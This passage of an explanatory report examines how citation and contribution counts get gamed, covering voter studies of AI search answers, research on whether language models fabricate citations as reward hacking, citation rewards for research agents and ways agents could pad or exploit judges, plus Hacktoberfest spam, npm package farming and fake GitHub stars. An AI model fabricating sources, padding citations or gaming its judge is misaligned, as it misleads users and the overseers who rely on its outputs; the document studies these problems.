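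To find out whether voters cared what the sources contained, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and label the page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Either would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

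Miroyan and colleagues conclude from the two coefficients that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but answer length could also explain the result. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of both kinds, and these voters liked long answers. The description of this regression does not mention a control for length. Without one, both coefficients could be positive and close together even if voters ignored the citations and simply favoured longer answers.

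The label "irrelevant" also covers some sources that come close to supporting the claim. When the researchers looked at such cases, they found invented connections, but also sources on a related subject and claims that differed only subtly from the page. A voter who clicked on one of these links might not have noticed anything wrong. The researchers also stress that the whole analysis is correlational.

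The votes supply training data, and the site also used them to rank the models. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted the scores for answer length, number of citations and type of source, the models' scores moved closer together, and those of the top three models, from the search company Perplexity, converged markedly. A developer who wanted a higher rank could have concluded that longer answers with more links would score better, although such answers may also happen to be better.

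### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou and colleagues reached a different result with data from SciArena, a similar platform for scientific questions. They analysed 12,249 comparisons, judged by 102 researchers, in which each answer had at least one citation and the judges had a clear preference. They also asked four language models to judge the same pairs. The human judges had access to the cited sources, while the models saw only the question and the answers.

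The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures by entropy:

C_D = −Σ p_i·log₂(p_i),

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source eight times has a diversity of 0. If it cites four sources twice each, the diversity is 2, and if it cites eight sources once each, 3. The model also controls for the length of the answers and for how much of each answer's content is missing from the other.

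The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
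| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. The effects are small, and the diversity effect is barely statistically significant. All four LLM judges favoured diversity more strongly than the researchers did, but they disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, which penalised frequent citation most, is the only one that its developers trained specifically as a reward model. A chatbot trained on Skywork's scores for such questions would probably learn to cite less often.

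Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions. Human judges again favoured diversity (+11.7 points) and disliked additional citations (−6.5), though the interval for the second estimate runs from −12.9 almost to zero. Human judges also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list (−10.1). The LLM judges did not penalise these mismatches as strongly, even though they can be spotted without access to the sources. The citations bought for the fictional scientist had a similar defect.

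### Why the two sets of voters differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. When diversity is held fixed, an extra citation is mostly a repeated one, so the −3.5 points on SciArena largely measure dislike of answers that keep citing the same sources. Search Arena's regression had no separate term for diversity, so its citation effect also included whatever voters liked about a wider range of sources. This difference does not fully reconcile the results, because for an answer that leads by one standard deviation on both citation count and diversity, the two effects add up to a loss of about 1.8 points on SciArena but a gain of about 5 on ResearchQA.

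The judges also differed. SciArena's scientific answers were judged by researchers, who may have been quicker to notice padding, while anyone could vote on Search Arena. However, none of these studies gave the same answers to both groups, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from that of the questions. The closest test was a small check on Search Arena, in which three experts re-judged 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

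Access to sources explains less than one might expect about why judges reward more citations. Both groups of people could look at the cited sources, while the four LLM judges could not. If lack of access were enough to make a judge reward quantity, all four LLM judges would have done so, but none did to a significant degree, and two preferred fewer citations. Access lets people check the sources, and its value depends on how many of them do.

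Differences in controls matter more. SciArena's estimates adjust for the length and content of answers, whereas part of the Search Arena result may be due to answers with more citations also being longer. SciArena also gave both models the same retrieved documents, so a longer list of references could not be evidence of a better search, but on Search Arena each model ran its own search. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when it could use more search results and 57.6% when it used fewer, and it also cited more sources in the first case. Some voters who seemed to favor more citations may have been favoring the extra research behind them.

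So an evaluator cannot assume that judges will push a model to add more citations. But a reward for diversity can also be gamed. A model that cites eight irrelevant references, each from a different website, gets the maximum score on the entropy formula with little more effort than citing one website eight times.

Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists in the ResearchQA answers without changing the rest of the text. When they changed publication years or shuffled the words in titles, all four LLM judges became 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping the web addresses so that each title pointed to the wrong page would hinder a reader trying to check a source the most, but it caused a drop of only 2 to 4 points, which was significant for just two judges. False years in the past hurt an answer more than years in the future, even though future years are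 obviously impossible. The judges respond to how a reference looks, but the experiment doesn't show how far they judge whether it is valid.

### References that do not exist

Language models don't only cite irrelevant sources, as in Search Arena, but also fabricate citations. The common explanation is that a model cannot recall a suitable reference, so it generates a plausible one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models fabricate citations because training has rewarded them for looking well sourced. He published his hypotheses and statistical methods before querying any model.

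The study uses 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, divided equally into three groups. "Known-real" questions have well-known citations. "Obscure-but-real" questions have a source that is rarely cited, usually between 2 and 49 times, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. "Unanswerable" questions concern works that do not exist, so the honest response is to cite nothing. A model that merely lacks the knowledge should behave much the same in the last two groups, because it can't produce a correct reference in either. Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most in the obscure-but-real group, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was greatest.

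He put the questions to twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from three series of openly available models, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each series has a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three post-trained checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, one after DPO on preference pairs, and the finished release.

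Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 responses. The first prompt contained only the question. The second also asked for at least two academic citations, and the third stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer but did not mention sources. An automated system looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search rechecked any that could not be confirmed there. A response counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and as honest if it had no citations.

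Asking for citations had opposite effects on base and post-trained models. In base models, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. In post-trained models, it rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. The study's main result is the difference between these two changes, an interaction of 47.8 percentage points. Asking post-trained models for a long answer raised fabrication only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the effect.

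The base models rarely cite anything and mostly produced no citations when asked for them, so the fall in their rate is not evidence of honesty. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base model Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as a post-trained model's would. He does not know why. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points.

A response with more citations is more likely to count as fabricated, even if the chance of fabrication per citation stays the same. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being fabricated, a response with one citation would count as fabricated 40% of the time and a response with two 64% of the time. Adjusting for citation count reduced the interaction on fifteen checkpoints from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from models citing more, though the adjustment cannot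 cleanly separate the influence of citation count from that of the prompt, because the prompt changes the count.

### The prediction that failed

Fabrication also rose with post-training when Naboulsi averaged over the prompts. For obscure-but-real questions, the estimated rate went from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The rate rose about as steeply for known-real questions, so the predicted concentration in obscure-but-real questions did not appear (odds ratio 1.09 per stage of training, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.21).

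A null result from twelve checkpoints is weak evidence, because the study had planned for 23 and had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Fifteen checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.93. This is moderate evidence that post-training encourages fabrication in general, rather than especially where a real source is hard to find.

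The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. Most of it had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and does not use scores from a judge. At that point, the odds of fabrication were about ten times those of the base models. They were about 17 times the base level after DPO and did not increase further. Preference training may have added to the rise, but the uncertainty around the two figures is too large to be sure. The example answers might have taught the models that a good answer includes references.

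Naboulsi himself raises a simpler rival explanation, that the models are following instructions, as post-training teaches them to. When a user asks for two citations, a model with no way to look anything up has to invent them to comply. The results from the prompt that welcomed uncertainty also fit this explanation, since the share of responses with any citation fell to 32%, from 68% under the plain question. The long-answer prompt cannot test this explanation because it did not ask for sources.

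### A judge that only counts

To test whether a careless evaluator would encourage fabrication, Naboulsi built a preference model that scored responses only on the number and format of their citations and on whether the authors' names and publication venues looked plausible. It did not check whether the cited works existed. He trained it on Llama-based responses and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo responses, each with one from the base model and one from the post-trained release. The preference model ranked the post-trained response higher in 86% of pairs.

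Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, with ties counted as half. Of those pairs, 856 were ties, 38 favoured the post-trained response and 10 favoured the other. Realistic names and formatting added almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a judge who counts citations favours the models that fabricate more, because those models cite more. It does not show that convincing fakes fool a judge.

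The constructed judge may not resemble real ones, because it was trained on model responses rather than people's votes. Skywork, an existing reward model, preferred answers with fewer citations on SciArena. The two results may still be compatible, since a judge could well prefer one citation to none but prefer fewer once an answer has many. The OLMo base model averaged 0.09 citations per response and the finished release 1.31, so the constructed judge was mostly comparing no citations with one, while Hou and colleagues excluded every pair in which an answer had none.

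### How far to trust the counts

The percentages depend on an automated system for detecting fabricated citations. It was tested on 150 citations, chosen to include many fabrications, which Naboulsi labelled by hand with no second annotator to check his labels. The system caught 78% of those he had identified as fabricated.

In the same sample, 8 of the 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had the language model re-examine 6,852 citations, and he reports results with and without the correction. Without it, the main interaction falls from 47.8 points to 33.5, which is still large. Partway through the work, the language model also became more likely to call citations fabricated. Naboulsi could not establish why, but he found no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others. The direction of the main result is much more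 reliable than any single percentage. The study covers only openly available models without web search, and its judge never applied the label for real sources that fail to support a claim, so it measures fabricated citations but not shallow ones.

His answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". To show that the reward causes fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training. For example, they could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for citing sources and one without, and compare how often each invents sources. The existing experiment used finished checkpoints, so it cannot separate the effect of a citation reward from the effects of other changes made in post-training.

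The most obvious safeguard is to give a citation no credit until a check confirms that its source exists. Naboulsi says this takes few resources compared with the alternative, but his figures suggest that it is hard to automate well. In an early test on 50 citations, database searches alone agreed with his labels only 46% of the time, and adding a language model with web search raised this to 96%. A system that approved every citation would have scored 88%, because most of them were real. In the later sample, 12 of the 60 citations that the language model flagged as fabricated were real.

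An existence check would also miss shallow citations, which only a reward that checks whether sources support the claims could address. At that false-alarm rate, one in five penalties would fall on a genuine reference. A model trained this way might learn to avoid citing works that are hard to find online, including the obscure ones that readers most need cited.

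## Weighting citations by how the source is used

Depth weighting targets the shallow citations that an existence check misses. Researchers tried it on academic papers years before developers used it to train AI research agents.

### Estimating how much a paper used a reference

Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring academic influence*, asked authors which references had most influenced their own papers, then looked for features of the text that predicted the answers. The best predictors were based on how often the body of the paper mentions the reference. Zhu and colleagues then built a version of the h-index that weights each citation by its number of mentions, and found it a better indicator of researchers' performance than the ordinary h-index.

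Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, labels some citations "highly influential". The approach goes back to Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), who labelled about 450 citations by hand and trained a classifier to find those where the new paper uses or extends the older one. The classifier found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of the citations it picked out were important.

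These figures are good enough for deciding which citations to look at first, but they would be a poor basis for payment. If 15% of citations are important, then out of 1,000 citations the classifier would pick out 135 of the 150 important ones and about 73 of the other 850. An unimportant citation would therefore have an 8.6% chance of passing as important. In the earlier worked example, depth weighting stopped working once 2.5% of shallow citations passed for real use.

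The error rate would probably rise if money or promotion depended on the result, because both studies used papers whose authors had no reason to game the weighting. An author who knows that mentions count can add a few sentences to refer to a friend's paper four times instead of once. Weighting by mentions would have removed most of the citations bought for the fictional scientist, but a seller can add mentions just as easily. The method also undervalues some honest uses, since a paper may depend entirely on a dataset that it mentions once.

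A 2026 proposal would divide credit by Shapley value, with a language model's help. The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games and pays each member of a group its average contribution. To apply it to a list of n references, let v(S) be the value of the paper that the authors could have written with only the references in the set S. The share of reference i is then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

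where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i.

Suppose a paper is worth 1. It needed dataset A and a method, which either B or C could have supplied. It also cites D but did not use it. A gets 2/3, B and C get 1/6 each, and D gets nothing. Unlike in an ordinary citation count, a longer reference list creates no extra credit, because the shares always add up to the paper's value.

Shapley shares reward authors for splitting their work. If a paper needed only two sources, A and B, each would get half the credit. If B's author had published the same work as two papers, and both were needed, she would get two thirds.

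A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe v. A paper with 30 references has more than a billion possible sets of references, and v for each set depends on what the authors would have managed without the others. A language model can only estimate this from the text, which the authors control, and they may want D to look indispensable.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

A developer training an AI agent can check citations more easily than a promotion committee can, because the developer has every document the agent retrieved and can automatically compare each citation with its source. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. The model's main reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question. The system also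 calculates a smaller, separate reward for citations in five steps.

1. It splits the answer into claims and notes which identifiers the answer cites for each claim. An identifier points to a snippet of text that the agent retrieved.
2. It calculates V, the share of the cited identifiers that match a real snippet. If the answer cites nothing, V is 0.
3. For recall, it joins all the snippets cited for a claim into one text. An LLM judge rates whether this text supports the claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
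4. For precision, the judge decides whether the joined text is relevant to the claim (1) or not (0). A claim without a citation gets 1.
5. It combines recall r and precision p for each claim into F = 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and averages F over all claims.

The citation reward is 0.6 × (average F) + 0.4 × V.

Consider an answer that makes a single claim, which needs a citation, and assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

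| What the answer cites | V | Recall | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apt source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The apt source and four irrelevant ones, all retrieved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The apt source and four invented identifiers | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Five irrelevant sources, all retrieved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The formula penalises fabricated citations but not padding with real ones. In the second row, the four irrelevant sources do not lower the reward, because the judge rates precision once for the joined text, which includes the relevant source. If the judge had rated each source separately, precision would have been 1/5 and the reward 0.6. The formula therefore favours citing all five snippets when an agent cannot tell which one supports its claim. Shao and colleagues do not test whether their model learned to do this.

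In the fourth row, an answer that cites five irrelevant sources gets 0.4, while one that cites nothing gets 0. This is less serious in a long answer, since one valid citation earns the whole 0.4 and adding more citations doesn't increase that term.

The rubrics may catch some of what the formula misses. During training, a language model compares the agent's answers and adds criteria, including negative ones for bad habits such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the claims match their sources perfectly. The model could also add a criterion against padding if it detects the padding.

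During reinforcement learning, citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. To see how much the citation reward contributed to overall performance, Shao and colleagues trained the model from step 650 to step 1,300 in two separate runs. The run that kept the citation reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, and the run that dropped it averaged 61.2.

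This shows that the model did not need the reward in the second half of the experiment. It is little evidence about the first half, when both runs used the reward and the model may have learned most of what it could from it. The final version of DR Tulu also had the citation reward only for its first 650 steps.

The comparison doesn't report citation precision and recall separately, but a collapse in citation quality is unlikely. The overall scores on the scientific benchmark match a plain average of four measures, including citation precision and recall. If those two had each fallen by 10 points, the overall score would have dropped by 5 unless the other two had risen. It was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without.

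### A penalty for citing every document

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) adds the penalty that DR Tulu's formula lacks. Its main aim is to teach search agents to admit when they cannot find an answer, but its method also rewards citations. The researchers expected agents to cite every retrieved document if the reward depended only on whether the necessary evidence was there.

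Their LLM judge therefore gives two scores. Coverage measures how much of the necessary evidence appears in the cited documents. Redundancy measures how many citations repeat one another or support nothing the answer needs. The penalty for redundancy is 0 if there are no such citations, 0.25 if they make up less than about a quarter of the total, 0.5 if they make up between a quarter and a half, and 1 if they make up more than half. An answer that cites a single source with all the necessary evidence gets full coverage and no penalty. If it also cites four useless sources, it still gets full coverage, but it gets the maximum penalty because 80% of its citations are useless.

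The training method compares 16 answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. It scores each answer by

A = 2 × W(outcome) + 3 × W(coverage) − 1 × W(redundancy),

where W subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The penalty thus depends on what the other answers do. If all 16 answers pad their citations equally, W(redundancy) is 0 for each of them and the penalty has no effect. It starts to work once some answers in the group cite more selectively.

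Coverage has three times the weight of redundancy, so padding can still score higher than guessing. Suppose an agent has retrieved five documents, only one of which contains the necessary evidence, and cannot tell which. In a group of ten answers with equal outcomes, five cite all the documents and five each cite one at random, with one of those guesses correct. The padded answers score about 2.1 each, and the guesses average −2.1. The correct guess scores 5.4, however, so the agent still gains most by learning to tell the documents apart.

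The penalty requires giving the judge the correct answer and a list of the facts that the citations should cover. The question sets used for training supply these, but few evaluators have them, and nobody has such a list for an open research question or a new scientific paper. The penalty can also be unfair to a careful agent, because it would count a second, independent source for a surprising fact as redundant.

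Zhang, Fan and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining in many ways, but never remove the citation term or the redundancy penalty. Their results therefore cannot show whether the penalty reduced padding or made the agents worse at anything else.

### Evidence that leads to the answer

A citation can fully support its sentence without contributing to the conclusion. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, a method for training agents on questions that take several searches to answer. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple factual statements with blanks for the names the agent has to find.

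A question might ask about a novelist who was born in a town with a Roman bridge and taught by a composer who won a prize in Vienna. It contains four statements: the novelist was born in the town, the town has a Roman bridge, the composer taught the novelist, and the composer won the prize. Three checks determine how many of these statements earn credit.

The final answer must first name the people and places a statement refers to. The judge then reads the cited pages and decides whether they fully support the statement with those names filled in. Finally, a program checks whether each supported statement connects to the agent's answer, either directly or through other supported statements. The reward is the share of all statements that pass all three checks.

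Suppose the agent names the right novelist and composer but picks a random town with a Roman bridge. Its cited pages support three of the four statements, but nothing connects the town to the novelist, so only the two statements about the composer count. The reward falls from 3/4 to 2/4. Without the last check, the agent could get credit for true, well-sourced facts unrelated to its answer.

This method doesn't penalise padding directly. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an irrelevant page doesn't lower the agent's reward. To stop agents from citing huge numbers of pages, the system reads at most 20 cited addresses. The trained agents stayed well below that limit, citing about four pages per answer on a sample of questions.

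Even so, the sample shows no sign of padding. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning and 4.3 after training with the new reward. The number of statements that passed all three checks rose from 4.5 to 5.2, out of about 10, so each cited page supported slightly more of these statements on average. Both numbers fell, to 3.5 pages and 4.0 statements, in a model trained only on whether its answer was right.

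The agent receives the rubric reward only if its final answer is correct, and that reward makes up at most 30% of the total. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested parts of this design on a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, and the average over BrowseComp and three similar benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
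|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| Correct answer and full rubric reward | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Without the check on names | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Without the check on connections | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward paid for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Removing the connection check eliminated more than half of the average gain. Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute this to agents that learned to find names that fit single statements but had no link to the answer, a form of gaming that the reward now allowed. Rewarding well-sourced wrong answers was worse than having no rubric reward. This suggests that a citation bonus works best alongside an independent test of the result, which academic papers rarely come with.

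None of these runs removes only the check that cited pages support the statements, so the experiment does not isolate that check's effect. Of the three training methods, only DR Tulu has a run without its citation term, and removing the term made no measurable difference.

### A discount for self-citation

Traxia, which gives AI agents an h-index, uses a much simpler weight. It counts a self-citation as 0.1 of a citation, regardless of how the citing text uses the source. This is milder than the full exclusion that Seeber and colleagues recommended for Italian scientists, and it leaves an agent a little credit for building on its own earlier results.

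The discount works well against an agent acting alone. Suppose agent A publishes ten papers, then ten more that each cite all of the first ten. At full weight, each of the first ten would have 10 citations, and A's h-index would be 10. With the discount, each would have a weighted total of 1, and A's h-index would be 1.

Suppose instead that agent B, which belongs to someone else, writes the ten citing papers. None of B's citations is a self-citation, so A's h-index is 10. A can then write ten more papers that cite B's, which gives B an h-index of 10 too. Two scientists could do the same, but they would need years to write the 30 papers, whereas two agents could write them in an afternoon.

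Lowering the discount from 0.1 to 0 would not affect this trade, because the rule depends only on who wrote the two papers. A weight based on use could in principle detect the trade, since B's papers probably make no real use of A's. AITRAP, an arena for AI agents, has several safeguards, including a bonus for depth.

### The judge as the weak point

A depth weight is also a proxy metric, and over thousands of training attempts an agent can learn what the judge scores highly. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of their model with the same rewards. The version that had not first learned from example answers earned the higher reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. One of several explanations they suggest is that it learned habits that raised its scores from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, but not from the benchmarks' judges.

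A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers written to satisfy it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on 164 statements with human ones and found that 95.1% were correct. The statements came from only ten attempts at answering questions, all by the model before reinforcement learning. The model had not yet been rewarded for convincing the judge, so the figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on answers from a model trained with that reward.

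## Open-source rewards for counted contributions: Hacktoberfest, GitHub stars and the tea token

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and improve. Much of it is on GitHub, a website where each project has a public folder called a repository. The people who run a project are called maintainers, and many are unpaid.

Someone outside a project can propose a change by sending its maintainers a pull request, which they can accept ("merge") or close. A package is software published for other programs to build on, and a program that needs it lists it as a dependency. A star is a mark that a GitHub user gives a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. All of these are easy to count, and all have attracted rewards.

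### A T-shirt for four pull requests

The cloud-hosting company DigitalOcean has run an event called Hacktoberfest every October since 2014, when 676 people took part. In 2020, it promised a T-shirt or a planted tree to anyone who completed four valid pull requests (DigitalOcean, 2020). Size didn't matter, so fixing a bug and adding a comma each counted as one pull request.

Some participants had been padding their totals for years. Maintainers labelled 1,861 pull requests as invalid in 2017 (0.8% of the total) and 11,083 in 2018 (2.7%), according to DigitalOcean (2018). In 2020, a popular YouTube video showed viewers how to make meaningless pull requests. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, an account from DigitalOcean's side, reports that thousands of people learned the trick from it.

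Susam's *Hacktoberfest Spam* describes a pull request that changed "this book" to "the book" without explanation. Its sender had proposed the same kind of edit to several other projects. Someone else wanted to add the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the HTML standard.

Domenic, one of the maintainers of that standard, and his colleagues had closed 11 spam requests before October began in his time zone, and about four more were arriving every hour. Each request sent a notification to the 485 people who followed the repository. A maintainer then had to open, judge, close and label the request, lock the discussion and report the sender. If every follower spent five seconds dismissing the notification, a single request would take up 40 minutes of their combined time. A spam pull request takes up other people's time as soon as it arrives, whereas a shallow citation takes up little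 until somebody checks it.

The rules at that point delayed the payout, and a request counted unless a maintainer labelled it as spam or invalid within seven days. Domenic saw that this would fail because a sender could keep trying new projects until he found one whose maintainers were away that week or did not label requests. If maintainers label nine worthless requests in ten, the sender needs 40 requests, on average, to get four through, so the safeguard can multiply the spam that maintainers have to read. DigitalOcean lengthened the wait to 14 days during the event. In *Hacktoberfest just changed its rules*, neoan noted the change while the published rules still gave the old figure. A longer wait helps only if a maintainer would eventually have objected to the request.

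### When silence stopped counting as approval

On 3 October 2020, DigitalOcean made Hacktoberfest opt-in for projects. A project joined by adding the topic "hacktoberfest" to its repository, and pull requests to that project counted only if a maintainer merged them, approved them or gave them a special label. Maintainers of other projects could still use the label to make individual requests count. Spam that maintainers ignored no longer counted, as it had under the old rule.

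Participants made 621,104 pull requests that year, according to the organisers' figures (Haggans, 2020). About 269,000 met the new standard. Another 114,944, or 30% of all those that counted, had qualified under the old rules in the about three days before the change. It is impossible to tell how many of these early pull requests were spam, because many honest participants also start on the first day.

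Maintainers labelled only 9,598 requests, or 1.5%, as spam or invalid. That is a smaller share than in 2018, although Haggans writes that there were more poor contributions in those first days than the organisers or GitHub had ever seen. The labels probably miss many worthless requests, because maintainers can close a request without labelling it, and it is then left out of the spam statistics. Cowley gives the same warning about later figures in *hacktoberfest-data*, his notes as the event's lead engineer.

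Requiring projects to opt in had a drawback for honest participants. In 2020, 172,599 pull requests, or 28%, went to projects that had not joined. Some were surely spam, but anyone who fixed a real bug in one of those projects got no credit for it. Another 34,595 went to projects that had joined, but the maintainers did not accept them.

It also moved the gaming elsewhere, because joining was free. Some people created fake repositories, had friends send them pull requests and approved them all, much like a citation ring. DigitalOcean responded by excluding such repositories. In 2020, the excluded repositories received 17,260 pull requests, nearly twice as many as maintainers labelled as spam or invalid. By Cowley's count, excluded repositories still accounted for far more pull requests than spam labels did in 2023. One respondent to a DigitalOcean survey complained that searching for participating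 projects turned up spam projects instead of real ones.

GitHub (2021) announced that maintainers could win the same prizes as contributors that year by accepting valid pull requests. This rewarded them for some of the work of checking requests. But only accepted requests counted, so the owner of a fake repository could now try to win a prize too.

### Bans and the end of the shirt

DigitalOcean already had a rule against participants who sent several spam requests, but it started banning them only in 2021. Two spam labels led to a ban. Suppose a spammer submits worthless requests one at a time, under the old rule that anything unlabelled counts. If maintainers label 90% of them, the spammer's chance of getting four counted before the second label is about 1 in 2,000. If they label half, the chance is 19%, and if they label a tenth, it is 92%. An honest contributor whose requests each run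 a 1% risk of a mistaken label has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban. The ban therefore rarely affects honest contributors and is effective against spammers, provided that maintainers label the spam and a banned sender can't simply open another account.

The same year, DigitalOcean cut the waiting period back to seven days, gave newcomers better guidance, excluded more projects and talked less about the shirt. In 2023 it replaced the shirt with badges and other digital rewards.

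| Year | Main change | People registered | Contributions that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Opt-in and maintainers' acceptance, from 3 October | 169,886 | 384,275 |
| 2021 | Bans, more exclusions, less emphasis on the shirt | over 141,000 | 294,451 |
| 2022 | Same approach to spam, 40,000 reward kits | 146,891 | 335,000 |
| 2023 | No shirt | 98,855 | 118,469 |

Quincy (2021), in *Hactoberfest 2021 recap*, credits the new rules with less spam and better contributions, based on what maintainers told the organisers. The number of people who completed the challenge fell from 66,798 to 46,676. Many rules changed at once and no group of projects kept the old ones, so the figures can't show which rule was responsible. They also can't separate spammers who gave up from honest people who found the rules too much trouble.

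The effect of removing the shirt is easier to judge, because Quincy (2022) describes much the same anti-spam rules as the year before. Registrations fell by a third between 2022 and 2023, and accepted contributions fell by 65%. Cowley thinks the change of reward is the likely cause. Maintainers had accepted the contributions counted here, so the weaker incentive probably reduced useful work as well as padding. The loss may be smaller than it looks, though. One survey respondent contributed all year and had only saved more of the work for October because of the shirt.

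### Packages that exist to depend on each other

Hacktoberfest's rules eventually depended on a maintainer's judgement. The tea protocol, a blockchain-based system that pays open-source developers in a cryptocurrency called TEA, relied more on the dependency graph, which shows which packages depend on which others. A package's reward was based partly on its place in that graph.

A dependency is like a citation because the author of a new package names an older one. It is usually better evidence of use, since a program stops working without a package it needs, whereas most articles would read the same without half their references. But an author can list a package as a dependency even if the code never calls it, and a package that the code does call may add little to the program.

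PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is the best-known way to score position in a network, and it shows where the weakness lies. Applied to packages, it gives package i the score

R(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ R(j)/L(j),

where the sum runs over every package j that depends on i, and L(j) is the number of dependencies that j lists. A package with important dependents scores more than one with the same number of obscure ones, which sounds like a good defence against padding.

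A useful package with 20 dependents, each of which has a score of 1 and lists five dependencies, scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 20 × 1/5 = 3.55. Suppose someone then publishes a worthless package and 1,000 empty ones that depend only on it. Each empty package scores just 0.15 because nothing depends on it, but the worthless package scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15 = 127.65. Alternatively, the 1,000 packages can form a circle in which each depends on the next. Each then scores 1, nearly seven times what it would score with no dependents. Tea's formula need not match this one for the attack to work, as long as each new package starts with some credit and can pass it on.

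A short program can publish packages continuously. OSV's *Malicious code in tealoveness74 (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Its scripts invented Indonesian-themed names and published more npm packages under them to inflate the developer's tea reputation score.

The security company Sonatype wrote about the campaign in April 2024, according to Briefly's *Worm flooding npm registry with token stealers still isn't under control*. It was still growing a year and a half later. In late October 2025, Amazon's security researchers began finding the packages with a new detection rule. Before Amazon published its results, other reports had counted about 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. AWS, Amazon's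 cloud-computing arm, reports that the researchers had flagged thousands of packages by 7 November and over 150,000 by 12 November. Sonatype soon put the total at 153,000.

Slashdot's *Security Researchers Spot 150,000 Function-less npm Packages in Automated 'Token Farming' Scheme* quotes Amazon's description of the scheme as one of the largest floods of packages in the history of open-source registries. As with Hacktoberfest, much of the burden fell on people who had not set up the reward. Amazon's researchers had to find and report the packages, and npm had to store them.

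Weighting by network position therefore does little on its own when anyone can add to the network for free. One fix would be to give the starting credit of 0.15 only to vetted packages. The 1,000 empty packages would then have nothing to pass on, and the worthless package would score 0. But an honest new package would also score 0 until a vetted project, or one that a vetted project relies on, started using it. A gamer could still raise his package's score by getting a single vetted project to list it as a dependency, and a plausible pull request might be enough to do that.

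### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub stars are the cheapest of these signals to buy. Developers use star counts to choose software, and investors use them to judge start-ups, so people sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports prices from $0.10 to about $2 per star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. By comparison, a citation for the fictional scientist on Google Scholar cost $6.

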